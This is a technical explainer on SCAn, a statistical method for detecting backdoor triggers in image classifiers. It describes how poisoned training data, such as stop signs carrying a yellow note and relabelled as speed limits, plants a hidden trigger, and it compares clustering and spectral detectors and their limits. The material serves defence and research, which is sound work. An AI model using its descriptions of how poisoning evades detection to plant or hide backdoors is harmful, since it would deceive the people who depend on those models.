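# Detecting backdoor triggers by statistical tests on a network's representations: the SCAn method

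## What a backdoor is and what an examiner can look at

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The US standards body NIST (2025) classes backdoors created through training as poisoning attacks, meaning attacks during a model's training stage, and dates the first such backdoor to 2017. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists backdoors in models for text, audio and program code, but most of the defences it covers are for image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list.

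Some detectors examine the model itself. Others examine inputs, looking for statistical traces in the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) works on inputs. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example is a classifier for US street signs that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained in *BadNets* (2017) to mistake stop signs with a small sticker on them for speed-limit signs. One of their stickers was a yellow Post-it note. In the longer 2019 journal version, Gu, Liu and colleagues report that the classifier made this mistake on more than 90 percent of stop signs with the note, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The attack also worked when they stuck a note on a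 real stop sign.

Training data can introduce such a backdoor into a network. To train a classifier on labelled pictures, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose that a few of the pictures show stop signs with a yellow note, and that somebody has labelled them "speed limit". The procedure cannot distinguish malicious labels from correct ones, so it lowers the error on those pictures in the same way as on all the others, and the network learns to associate the note with "speed limit". The network still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly because they have the right label in the training data.

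In this example, "stop" is the source class, the true class of the altered pictures, and "speed limit" is the target class, whose label they receive. A stop sign with the note on it is a triggered input. A real speed-limit sign that the network labels "speed limit" is a native input of the target class.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small fraction of the training data. On a German traffic-sign dataset, Tang and colleagues mislabelled 200 triggered pictures from a single class, about 0.5 percent of the training set. The resulting network gave the target label to 99.6 percent of triggered pictures from that class, a figure called the attack success rate. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 96.5 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for a network without a backdoor.

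The usual way of checking a model therefore does not reveal the backdoor. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user measures the model's accuracy on held-out labelled pictures and accepts the model if the accuracy is high enough. None of those pictures contains a yellow note, so they don't trigger the backdoor.

### Which inputs a trigger works on

A source-agnostic backdoor has a trigger that works on inputs of any class. For example, the network classifies a stop sign, a yield sign or a no-entry sign as "speed limit" whenever the sign has a yellow note on it. A source-specific backdoor has a trigger that works only on inputs from one or a few chosen classes. If the chosen class is stop signs, the network still classifies a yield sign with the note on it as a yield sign.

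In practice, source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors differ in degree. Tang and colleagues measured how often pictures with the trigger received the target label. In one network with a source-agnostic backdoor, 95.8 percent of triggered pictures from all classes did. In one with a source-specific backdoor, 98.0 percent of triggered pictures from the source class did, as did 4.7 percent of those from other classes. The distinction matters for detection because many early detectors looked for a pattern that changes the label of every picture it is added to. Gao and colleagues remarked in 2020 that most attacks and countermeasures still dealt with the source-agnostic kind.

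The yellow note looks the same on every sign, but an input-specific trigger, also called dynamic, differs from input to input. It might be a faint distortion computed separately for each photograph, so that no two triggered pictures share a visible pattern. A backdoor could combine an input-specific trigger with either arrangement of source classes. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that most evaluations still relied on simple, visible patches.

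### A picture as a point, a class as a cloud

A network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The street-sign network that Tang and colleagues used takes in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers. After several layers it has reduced them to 512. The last layer turns these 512 numbers into 43 scores, one for each kind of sign, and a final function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In symbols, for an input x,

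F(x) = softmax(L(R(x))),

where L is the last layer and R(x) is the list of numbers that goes into it. R(x) is the representation of x.

Each picture gives a vector of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions. The last layer receives only R(x), so training can get the labels right only by moving the points for each class to places where the last layer gives them the same label. The points for speed-limit signs therefore form a cloud. Its centre reflects what the signs have in common, and its spread reflects differences between photographs, such as the light, the angle and the dirt on the sign.

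When a stop sign carries the yellow note, the network labels it "speed limit", so its point must lie in the region that the last layer assigns to that label. But the region is large, and the point need not fall in the middle of the cloud of genuine speed-limit signs. Triggered inputs may form a second cloud in the same region, and its distance from the genuine one depends on the kind of backdoor.

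### What the test compares

A "forensic" examiner, in this context, works from evidence by searching for traces of an attack in a collection of inputs that may already contain it. The term is used elsewhere in the field, for example in the subtitle of *BEAGLE* (2023). Many detectors instead start from the model and a small set of clean pictures, and try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small pattern that makes the model misclassify those pictures. *BEAGLE* includes experiments with five scanners of this kind. A forensic examiner does not have to reconstruct anything or know in advance what the trigger looks like, which class is the target, or whether there has been an attack at all.

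For each label, SCAn takes all the inputs that received it and tests whether their representations form one group or two. In the running example, the pictures labelled "stop" are stop signs, and one group describes them well enough. The pictures labelled "speed limit" include both genuine speed-limit signs and stop signs with yellow notes. A class with such a mixture is called infected. SCAn uses the labels recorded in the data when it examines a training set, and the labels the model assigns when it examines inputs to a working model. If the backdoor is effective, the two labels agree on nearly all triggered inputs.

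*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which introduces a rival detector and analyses SCAn in an appendix, puts the mixture in symbols. The infected class has n₁ native inputs, whose representations scatter around a centre u₁, and n₂ triggered inputs, whose representations scatter around a different centre u₂. The mean of the whole pool is then

(n₁u₁ + n₂u₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

If the pool has 900 native inputs and 100 triggered ones, its mean lies a tenth of the way from u₁ to u₂ and may not represent either group well. The examiner sees only the 1,000 points and has to work out whether they have two centres.

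SCAn depends on a gap between the representations of triggered stop signs and those of native speed-limit signs, two sets to which the network gives the same label. This gap is easy to confuse with the one between stop signs with the note and stop signs without it. Those two sets show the same kind of sign, so any systematic difference between their representations comes from the trigger. The difference must be substantial in at least one sense, because the network gives the two sets different labels. A wide gap between triggered and ordinary stop signs is therefore no evidence that SCAn will succeed.

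The two comparisons also require different knowledge. Comparing triggered stop signs with ordinary ones requires knowing which inputs are triggered and what they really show. Researchers who planted the backdoor know this, and so does an examiner whose detector has already identified the triggered inputs. Someone with a poisoned training set has both kinds of stop sign, but the triggered ones have the wrong label and aren't marked as triggered. Gao and colleagues describe a method, the epistemic classifier, that makes a similar comparison indirectly. It compares an incoming picture, layer by layer, with its nearest neighbours among the training examples. The hypothesis is that a triggered input starts near its source class and moves towards the target class in later layers. SCAn's comparison requires only the class labels, which any classified collection has.

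### Three situations

An examiner's options depend on what the attacker could do and what the examiner has received as a result. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls some sources of the training data and can alter that data at will, but has no access to the training process or the finished model's weights. The attacker knows the network's architecture and training settings, and may know about SCAn. The examiner has all the data and can compute the representation of any input, but does not interfere with the training. The examiner also has a clean set, a small collection of inputs believed to be free of triggers. In the experiments, this set ranged from 10 percent of the training set to 1 percent or less. For the street signs, 1 percent is about 390 pictures. Abad and colleagues call having such a set a standard assumption in the literature.

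The examiner's task is easiest when they hold the training set. For example, a company might have trained a classifier on photographs of street signs collected from volunteers, and now want to know whether any contributor added malicious pictures. If one did, the triggered pictures are in the company's own files, and the examiner can check every class. Gao and colleagues distinguish six ways for a backdoor to get into a model: tampered software libraries, outsourced training, downloaded models, collected data, collaborative training and changes to a model already in use. They conclude that the attacker is likely to hand over triggered inputs before the attack only when the backdoor enters through collected data.

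An examiner may instead watch live inputs. The operator of a classification service sees each picture as it comes in, together with its representation and label. The origin of the backdoor matters less here, because an attacker must eventually send a triggered input to use it. But the examiner has to judge inputs one at a time, soon after they arrive, and has little to compare the early ones with.

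The examiner may instead have only the model and some clean data. This is the position of anyone who downloads a trained network, or of a user who outsources training and gets back a set of weights, as in the original scenario of Gu and colleagues. No triggered input is available, and Gao and colleagues list SCAn among the methods that require access to poisoned data.

### The datasets

Tang and colleagues used four image datasets. Most of the detailed experiments use GTSRB, a German benchmark for recognising traffic signs, which has 43 classes and 39,209 training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images of everyday objects and animals in ten classes. ILSVRC2012, better known as ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training images of general objects in roughly a thousand classes. MegaFace has about four million photographs of faces, with a class for each of 647,608 people.

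Class sizes vary widely. GTSRB has about 900 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, while MegaFace has about six, so each of its classes forms only a sparse cloud of points. This selection of datasets is broader than most. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73 percent of defences had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20 percent on ImageNet.

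### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector may flag single inputs, classes or whole models, and a rate for one of these cannot be compared with a rate for another. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of infected items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are infected. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

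A poor result shows why an examiner needs several of these measures. Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a well-known 2019 detector that tries to reconstruct triggers, on 1,376 GTSRB networks with source-specific backdoors. Each network has 43 classes, one of them the target, which makes 59,168 classes to judge. Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes and 3,096 of the 57,792 clean ones. Recall was therefore 6.5 percent, precision 2.8 percent (89 of 3,185 flagged classes), and F1 3.9 percent. The false positive rate was 5.4 percent, so the detector flagged infected classes hardly more often than clean ones. Its accuracy was still 92.6 percent because nearly all the classes were clean, and a detector that never flagged anything would have reached 97.7 percent.

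Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more infected items but raises more false alarms. An ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Tang and colleagues usually fix the true positive rate, for instance at 95 percent, and report the corresponding false positive rate. How low that rate has to be depends on the number of classes. With one infected class out of 43, a false positive rate of 5 percent means about two false alarms, while on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would mean about fifty.

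## How triggered inputs differ from benign ones inside the network

The network gives triggered stop signs and real speed-limit signs the same label as long as their representations fall in the same region, and with most backdoors they fall in different parts of that region. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) plotted the representations of the target class's training pictures for a range of known backdoors on CIFAR-10, and the triggered pictures consistently formed a separate cluster. They call the expectation that triggered and benign pictures will separate this way the latent separability assumption, where "latent" refers to the network's internal representations.

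Triggered inputs may differ from benign ones inside the network for two reasons, which can both be true. Suppose a backdoor makes the network classify a stop sign with a yellow note on it as a speed-limit sign. The network has to outweigh everything in the picture that indicates a stop sign, so it tends to learn a very strong response to the note, which only triggered inputs produce. The note may also work as a shortcut. It has nothing to do with the features that distinguish speed-limit signs, so the network in effect learns two unrelated tasks with the same answer, and has no particular reason to represent their inputs in the same way.

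### How far the trigger decides the label

Tang and colleagues tested how much a network relies on the trigger alone. They trained networks on GTSRB with a small box as the trigger and varied the number of source classes from one to ten. Each source class contributed 200 triggered pictures. They then put the box on pictures from all 43 classes and counted how many the networks classified as the target class.

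With a single source class, the network assigned 54.6 percent of all signs with the box to the target class, although the box had changed the label of only one kind of sign in training. The triggered pictures made up only 0.5 percent of the training data. The number of source classes mattered more here than the number of triggered pictures. With 2,000 triggered pictures, the share was 67.1 percent when they came from one class and 95.8 percent when they came from ten.

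Tang and colleagues also put the box on random images that contained no sign. At least 98.7 percent of these images received the target label, even in the networks with a single source class. The researchers infer that the trigger mostly determines a triggered input's representation, whatever else the picture shows, and call this the dominance of the trigger.

The single-source networks assigned 98.7 percent of the images without a sign to the target class but only 54.6 percent of real signs, so the content of a real sign could still outweigh the box almost half the time.

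Plots of the representations fit this account. Tang and colleagues projected the representations onto their first two principal components, the two directions in which the points spread most. In a backdoored network, triggered pictures from two source classes partly merged but stayed apart from the native pictures of the target class.

### Activation Clustering

Two detectors from 2018 look for this gap directly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed one of them, Activation Clustering, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They argue that the network gives native and triggered inputs the same label for different reasons. It recognises a speed-limit sign by its speed-limit features, but gives a triggered stop sign the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with the note. This explanation gives the source class a larger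 role than strict trigger dominance does, but both predict the same two clusters.

The examiner trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training picture through it, and keeps the representations. On the MNIST digits, Chen and colleagues got better results from the last hidden layer alone than from several layers together. The examiner then groups the representations by label and handles each class separately.

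The next step is to reduce the number of dimensions, because with hundreds of dimensions, near and far points become hard to tell apart by distance. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another. Tang and colleagues kept ten of these directions when they reproduced the method.

The 2-means algorithm then divides the points into two clusters. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

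But 2-means returns two clusters for any class, including a clean one, so the examiner still has to decide whether the division means anything. One way is the silhouette score. For each point, let p be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and q its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is

(q − p) / max(p, q),

and the score for the class is the average over all its points. It is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they run into each other. A high score suggests that the class is infected, and the examiner then suspects the smaller cluster. Ideally a clean set shows what score to expect from a clean class. Without one, Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, based on their three datasets.

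An examiner can also compare the sizes of the two clusters. A clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves, while a class with 900 native and 100 triggered inputs should split about nine to one. Another check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and see how it labels the pictures in that cluster. If they are stop signs with notes, the new network should label most of them "stop".

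One test case was the running example of stop signs with notes on them, using pictures from an American dataset called LISA. Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each of the two "speed limit" clusters, and one average clearly showed a stop sign with a note on it.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) still uses this kind of clustering. It fits two centres to each class and proves that the clusters match the clean and poisoned groups with high probability, provided that the true centres are far enough apart. The uncertainty about a centre shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs around it, so the centre of a small triggered group is harder to estimate. The proof assumes this separation, and only experiments can show whether a real backdoor produces it.

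### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each input a score and form no clusters. For the n pictures with a given label, the examiner computes the mean representation R̂ and subtracts it from each one. The results form the rows of a matrix, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred points spread most. The score of picture xᵢ is the square of its position along that direction:

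τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².

The examiner removes the highest-scoring pictures in each class and then retrains the network. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of triggered pictures that the examiner thinks possible. Clean classes therefore lose pictures too, and the procedure doesn't show which class is infected.

In the pool of 900 native and 100 triggered inputs, let d be the distance between the two centres and ε the triggered share, here 0.1. The gap between the centres adds ε(1 − ε)d², or 0.09d², to the variance along the line joining them. If that is large compared with the ordinary spread, v points nearly along this line. The native centre is 0.1d from the overall mean, and the triggered centre is 0.9d from it. The score is the square of this distance, so the triggered centre's score is 81 times the native centre's. If the pool had equal numbers of both,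 the two centres would have the same score, and the method could not use it to tell the groups apart.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10 percent triggered inputs, the centres have to be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1 percent about 24.5σ. These distances are sufficient rather than necessary, and the proof makes no attempt to find the smallest constant, so the method may well succeed with a narrower gap. The formula does show that rarer triggered inputs need a wider one.

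In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues altered a single pixel in pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. Adding these pictures to the bird class moved the mean of its representations by about 6 units, compared with the mean's length of about 79 units. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the direction of greatest variation, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second-largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The same calculation on the raw pixels gave a signal too weak for detection. They suggest that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well.

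The choice of statistic matters too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as a case where the two groups do not separate well. Tran and colleagues report the raised singular value for the same dataset and kind of trigger, so a gap that is faint overall may still be visible along one well-chosen direction. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) extends Tran and colleagues' method from images to models of program code.

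### Backdoors that work on one source class

With a source-specific backdoor, the network can't respond to the trigger alone. If a note has to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but not change how it classifies a yield sign, the network must respond to the combination of a note and a stop sign. To recognise the stop sign, it needs the same features that it uses for ordinary signs. The trigger therefore no longer dominates the representation of a triggered input, which becomes a blend of trigger and source content.

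Tang and colleagues found that a source-specific backdoor weakened the separation on GTSRB. Triggered images and the target class's own images overlapped when projected onto two principal components, whereas they had formed separate groups under a source-agnostic backdoor. The silhouette scores from Activation Clustering no longer clearly distinguished the target class from clean classes. They expected Spectral Signatures to fail as well, but left out the results for lack of space. They describe Spectral Signatures as Activation Clustering with two principal components, but the published algorithm uses one direction and does no clustering.

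A two-dimensional plot can hide a gap that exists in the other 510 dimensions, and Qi and colleagues have a similar reservation about the finding. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as flips), a source-specific backdoor still left a notable separation. Their plot used t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Because the two plots differ in dataset and projection as well as in training, they don't establish that augmentation made the difference. They do suggest that source-specific backdoors narrow the gap without necessarily closing it, and SCAn relies on the gap that remains.

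Qi and colleagues also found that a backdoor can work even when the triggered and native inputs of the target class do not form distinct clusters. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied Activation Clustering to speech language models, and under one of the attacks, the triggered samples formed no apparent cluster within the target class.

### Measuring the shift that a trigger causes

Several groups have recently measured how a trigger changes an input's representation R. They take a picture x, add the trigger to get x′, and compute R(x′) − R(x). The average of this difference over many pictures is a vector b, often called the trigger direction. They can compute it because they know the trigger.

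This is the comparison between stop signs with and without the note, and SCAn needs the one between triggered stop signs and real speed-limit signs. Simple geometry connects the two. Suppose that the trigger moves every input by the same b. If the source class has its centre at uₛ and the target class at uₜ, triggered inputs gather around uₛ + b, and their distance from the native inputs is

‖uₛ + b − uₜ‖.

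This is zero only if b equals uₜ − uₛ. With a source-agnostic backdoor, a single b can't equal uₜ − uₛ for several source classes because their centres differ, so triggered inputs from nearly all classes must be offset from the native centre. A source-specific backdoor has only one or a few source classes, so a near match is possible.

Training doesn't require an exact match either. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, computed the smallest single shift s that moves a whole set of clean inputs into the target class k. In symbols, they minimise ½‖s‖² on condition that

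(wₖ − wⱼ) · (R(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0

for every input xᵢ and every other class j, where wₖ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. On CIFAR-10, this s closely resembled the measured trigger shift. The condition only asks that the points cross into the target class's region, and says nothing about reaching the native cloud. If real triggers do little more than that, a gap is what one would expect. All the backdoors in these experiments were source-agnostic.

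In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trigger direction causes the wrong label or merely accompanies it. They studied networks that cut a picture into patches and process the patches together, and altered the weights so that the layers could no longer produce any output along that direction. Across 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The backdoor in these models therefore depended largely on one direction.

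Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, measured the average shift that a trigger causes in a network's representations. They subtracted it from the representations of triggered inputs at five depths and checked whether the network then predicted the true label. They tried seven kinds of backdoor in each of three combinations of network and dataset. For a simple patch on GTSRB, the subtraction raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 3.7 to 96.5 percent at the best depth, about the same as on clean pictures. In ten of the 21 cases, accuracy at the best depth was within one percentage point of the clean figure. The largest shortfall was for an input-specific trigger, where accuracy reached 84.1 percent, compared with 97.5 percent on clean pictures.

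Subtracting the average shift caused by the trigger often worked best in early layers. After the last block of layers, it restored only 73.6 percent of the labels for the patch on GTSRB. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that later layers discard some of the picture's content. That fits trigger dominance, because if triggered inputs from different classes have merged, subtracting one average shift can't return each one to its own class.

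The gap between triggered and benign inputs that SCAn relies on can vary from layer to layer. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) measured the angle between each input's representation and the centre of the target class at each layer, for triggered inputs and for inputs that truly belong to that class. The two groups differed most at one of the later layers, which the paper calls the critical layer and which is not necessarily the last. Similarly, Tran and colleagues removed the most triggered pictures, on average, when they used the second-to-last residual unit of their network. SCAn uses only the representation just before the class scores, so it may not measure the gap where it is widest.

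## First step: model how clean inputs vary

A source-specific backdoor can place the representations of triggered stop signs so close to those of real speed-limit signs that clustering the class on its own misses the gap. But whether a gap is small depends on how much ordinary photographs vary in the same direction. Changes in lighting, angle and dirt spread a sign's representations widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so even a short gap is suspicious in a direction where ordinary photographs barely differ.

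In a two-dimensional example, lighting gives the speed-limit signs a variance of 100 along the first axis, and all other differences give them a variance of 1 along the second. A tenth of the pool consists of triggered stop signs with the same spread, but centred 6 units away along the second axis. This gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 3.24 to the pool's variance along that axis, for a total of 4.24. The method of Tran and colleagues scores inputs along the direction of greatest spread, which is still the lighting axis, so it would detect the lighting and miss the trigger. An examiner who knows the ordinary variances can first divide each coordinate by its ordinary standard deviation, which is 10 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The pool's variances become 1 and 4.24, so it now spreads most along the axis that separates the triggered signs from the rest.

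SCAn estimates the ordinary spread of representations from the clean set and applies that estimate to every class. Tang and colleagues divide the method into five steps. In the first three, the examiner runs both the clean set and the suspect data through the network to get their representations, estimates from the clean set how representations vary, and uses that estimate to locate the centre of each class in the suspect data.

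### Identity and variation

SCAn treats the representation r of a picture from class t as a sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + ε.

The identity μₜ is the same for all pictures in the class. The variation ε differs from picture to picture, for example because one has a shadow across the sign. Both are vectors of the same length as r, which has 512 entries for the street-sign network.

SCAn also assumes that both parts follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on zero:

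μ ~ N(0, S_μ) and ε ~ N(0, S_ε).

The examiner first has to subtract the average of all representations so that they are centred at zero. The between-class covariance matrix, S_μ, describes how the identities of different classes scatter. The within-class covariance matrix, S_ε, describes how pictures scatter around the identity of their class. The diagonal of each matrix holds the variances of the 512 numbers, and the other entries record how each pair of numbers varies together.

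The model rests on two assumptions. The first, which Tang and colleagues call two-component decomposition, is that every representation splits into an identity and a variation that are independent of each other. The second, universal variation, is that the variation, ε, has the same distribution in every uninfected class and among the native inputs of an infected class. For example, a shadow should move the representation of a yield sign in the same way as that of a speed-limit sign.

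Both ideas come from face recognition. A smile changes most faces in much the same way, so a system can learn its effect from one set of people and apply it to another. In 2004 Xiaogang Wang and Xiaoou Tang split face images into differences between people, differences between photographs of the same person, and noise. Di Tang and colleagues keep the first two parts and assume that a well-trained network has removed most of the noise. The label doesn't depend on differences between photographs of the same person, but they argue that networks often represent these differences anyway because they are a strong, recurring signal in the images.

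Universal variation lets an examiner judge a suspect class by the spread of other classes. The speed-limit pictures may contain triggered inputs, which would distort an estimate of spread based on them alone, so the examiner can use clean pictures of all 43 signs. Sharing one covariance matrix also lets the examiner test very small classes, such as those in MegaFace, because the matrix can be estimated from clean photographs of many people rather than a handful of photographs of one person.

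### Estimating the two covariances

The examiner observes only r, not its parts. Knowing the identities would be enough to calculate both covariance matrices, since subtracting the identities from r gives the variations, but working out the most likely identities requires the matrices. An expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore starts with rough values for the matrices and alternates between estimating the identities and recalculating the matrices. Tang and colleagues use a version similar to the one that Dong Chen, Xudong Cao and colleagues proposed for faces in *Bayesian Face Revisited* (2012).

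The E-step computes the expected identity of each class, given the current matrices. Two different pictures from one class share only their identity, so the covariance between their representations is S_μ. The covariance of a single picture's representation is S_μ + S_ε. For a class with m clean pictures, these two facts lead to

μ = S_μ (F + mG) (r₁ + … + rₘ),

where F = S_ε⁻¹ and G = −(mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹ S_μ S_ε⁻¹. Multiplying this out gives a shorter form:

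μ = S_μ (mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹ (r₁ + … + rₘ).

The variation of picture j is whatever remains, εⱼ = rⱼ − μ.

The M-step updates the matrices by setting S_μ to the covariance of the identities just computed and S_ε to the covariance of the variations. The examiner repeats both steps until the matrices stop changing.

With a single dimension, the matrices become plain numbers and the E-step is easy to do by hand. Let S_μ = 4 and S_ε = 1, and suppose that a class has three pictures with representations 2, 3 and 4. Their sum is 9, so

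μ = 4 × 9 / (3 × 4 + 1) = 36/13 ≈ 2.77.

The ordinary mean is 3. The identity is lower because, in the model, identities scatter around zero with a variance of 4, so a class centred far from zero is less likely than one closer to it. The mean of three pictures is also uncertain, with a variance of 1/3. Weighting by these two variances gives an identity of 12/13 of the mean.

The correction shrinks as the number of pictures grows. A single picture at 3 would give an identity of 2.4, and six pictures with a mean of 3 would give 2.88. With 900 pictures, about the size of an average GTSRB class, the identity would be 2.999. The difference between the identity and the mean matters for a dataset like MegaFace but hardly matters for the street signs in GTSRB.

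Tang and colleagues call their procedure "EM-like", and it leaves out part of the usual M-step. A textbook version would add the remaining uncertainty about each identity, a variance of 4/13 in the example, to both covariances. Without this addition, the estimated variation is too small when classes have few clean pictures. In the one-dimensional example, the shortfall is about a third with three pictures per class and about 1 percent with 91, the average number per class in 10 percent of GTSRB. Even the larger error may do little harm, because SCAn compares the classes with one another and an error in the shared matrix affects them all.

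In the third step, the examiner keeps the matrices fixed and applies the identity formula to each class in the suspect data. This gives a good estimate of the centre of a clean class, but for an infected class it gives a single point between the centres of the native and triggered inputs.

### Which layer to use

SCAn can use layers other than the one just before the class scores. BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, includes a version of SCAn called *detection_pretrain.scan*. Its documentation lists the layer and the number of clean samples as settings for the user to choose. Two published results for SCAn may therefore come from different layers and different amounts of clean data.

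A wider layer needs more clean data because its covariance matrix has more entries to estimate. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 numbers and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

The examiner also has to estimate the matrix separately for each network. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on GTSRB with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting weights, and computed S_ε for each. The distance between the matrices of two networks was about as large as the matrices themselves. An estimate from one network is therefore useless for another, even one trained on the same data for the same task.

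### How much clean data

In their main experiments on GTSRB, ImageNet and MegaFace, Tang and colleagues used a random 10 percent of each dataset as the clean set. To compare SCAn with other detectors on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 clean images from the test set. When they shrank the clean set, they found that 0.3 percent of the dataset was still enough to tell the target class from the others, although attacks with many triggers require more clean data.

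On GTSRB, 0.3 percent is about 118 pictures, fewer than three per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 118 pictures can show spread in at most 118 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 394 of the 512 dimensions. Such a matrix has no inverse, but the published formulas use S_ε⁻¹, both here and when SCAn later splits a class in two. A clean set of 1 percent, roughly 390 pictures, is also too small to give an invertible matrix.

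A program therefore has to use a substitute for the inverse. One common substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions where the clean pictures vary and ignores the others. Another is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting. The choice could affect what SCAn detects. If the gap between triggered and native inputs lies in a direction where the clean pictures don't vary, the pseudo-inverse removes it. Adding a constant makes the gap look very large, but it does the same to any harmless difference in that direction. The result for 0.3 percent is encouraging, but it depends on this choice, which the formulas don't specify.

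Rival detectors avoid this problem by not estimating a full covariance matrix. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* cites the small number of clean pictures as one reason for treating each feature separately and measuring its spread by the median distance from the median. Its detector used 30 clean pictures per class and could still identify the infected class with eight. *TED++* (2025), which follows inputs through several layers, reports near-perfect detection with five clean examples per class. On GTSRB, that would be 215 pictures, compared with about 118 for SCAn at its lowest setting. SCAn's total can be this low because all classes contribute to one matrix.

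### How clean the clean set must be

The clean set may contain triggered pictures that the examiner doesn't know about. Tang and colleagues tested how this affects SCAn by adding triggered pictures to the set, from 1 to 25 percent of each class. SCAn remained effective up to 17 percent. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* reports a similar limit for its own detector, which tolerated five contaminated pictures among the 30 for each class.

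In the two-dimensional example, contamination does damage by inflating the estimated variance. If 17 percent of the supposedly clean pictures in every class carried the trigger and lay 6 units away along the second axis, they would add 0.17 × 0.83 × 36 ≈ 5.1 to the estimated variance along that axis. The examiner would take this for ordinary variation, and the gap would measure about 2.4 standard deviations instead of 6. If only one of 43 equally large classes contained such pictures, averaging over all the classes would reduce their effect, and the gap would still measure about 5.7 standard deviations.

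Even a clean set with no triggers can mislead if its pictures vary less than the suspect ones. In the experiments, both sets came from the same datasets and so showed the same range of conditions. But if an examiner's clean photographs were all taken on sunny afternoons and a third of the suspect ones were taken at night, S_ε will contain too little variation in lighting. The night photographs could then look like a second group in every class.

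### Estimating the spread from contaminated data

Robust statistics can remove the need for a clean set, because its estimates stay accurate when a small part of the data is corrupt. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) apply it to the method of Tran and colleagues. They found that in real data the gap between triggered and native inputs often lies in low-variance directions, as in the two-dimensional example, and that the original method then fails.

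SPECTRE works on one class at a time. It first reduces the representations to the k directions in which they spread most. A robust estimator then computes the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ that the class would have without its corrupt part. The next step, called whitening, rescales every representation h:

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂).

After whitening, clean inputs have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any direction with a much larger variance is suspicious. SPECTRE gives each input a score that combines its overall distance from the centre with its position along the directions where the whitened data still varies most. The examiner removes the inputs with the highest scores and retrains the network.

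An ordinary covariance estimate would defeat the purpose of whitening because it includes the triggered inputs. In the two-dimensional example, it would put the variance along the second axis at 4.24. Dividing by that figure gives both axes a variance of 1, so the gap is no longer the direction of greatest spread. Hayase and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 125 pictures of trucks, each with a single-pixel trigger, to the 5,000 pictures labelled "deer". Without whitening, the procedure removed none of the triggered pictures. Whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 51, and whitening with the robust one removed 124.

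They also checked whether the backdoor survived. With 250 triggered pictures in the training data, a network retrained after Tran and colleagues' procedure still gave the target label to 88.0 percent of triggered test pictures, compared with 0.1 percent after SPECTRE. They made the same comparison with clustering, but not with SCAn.

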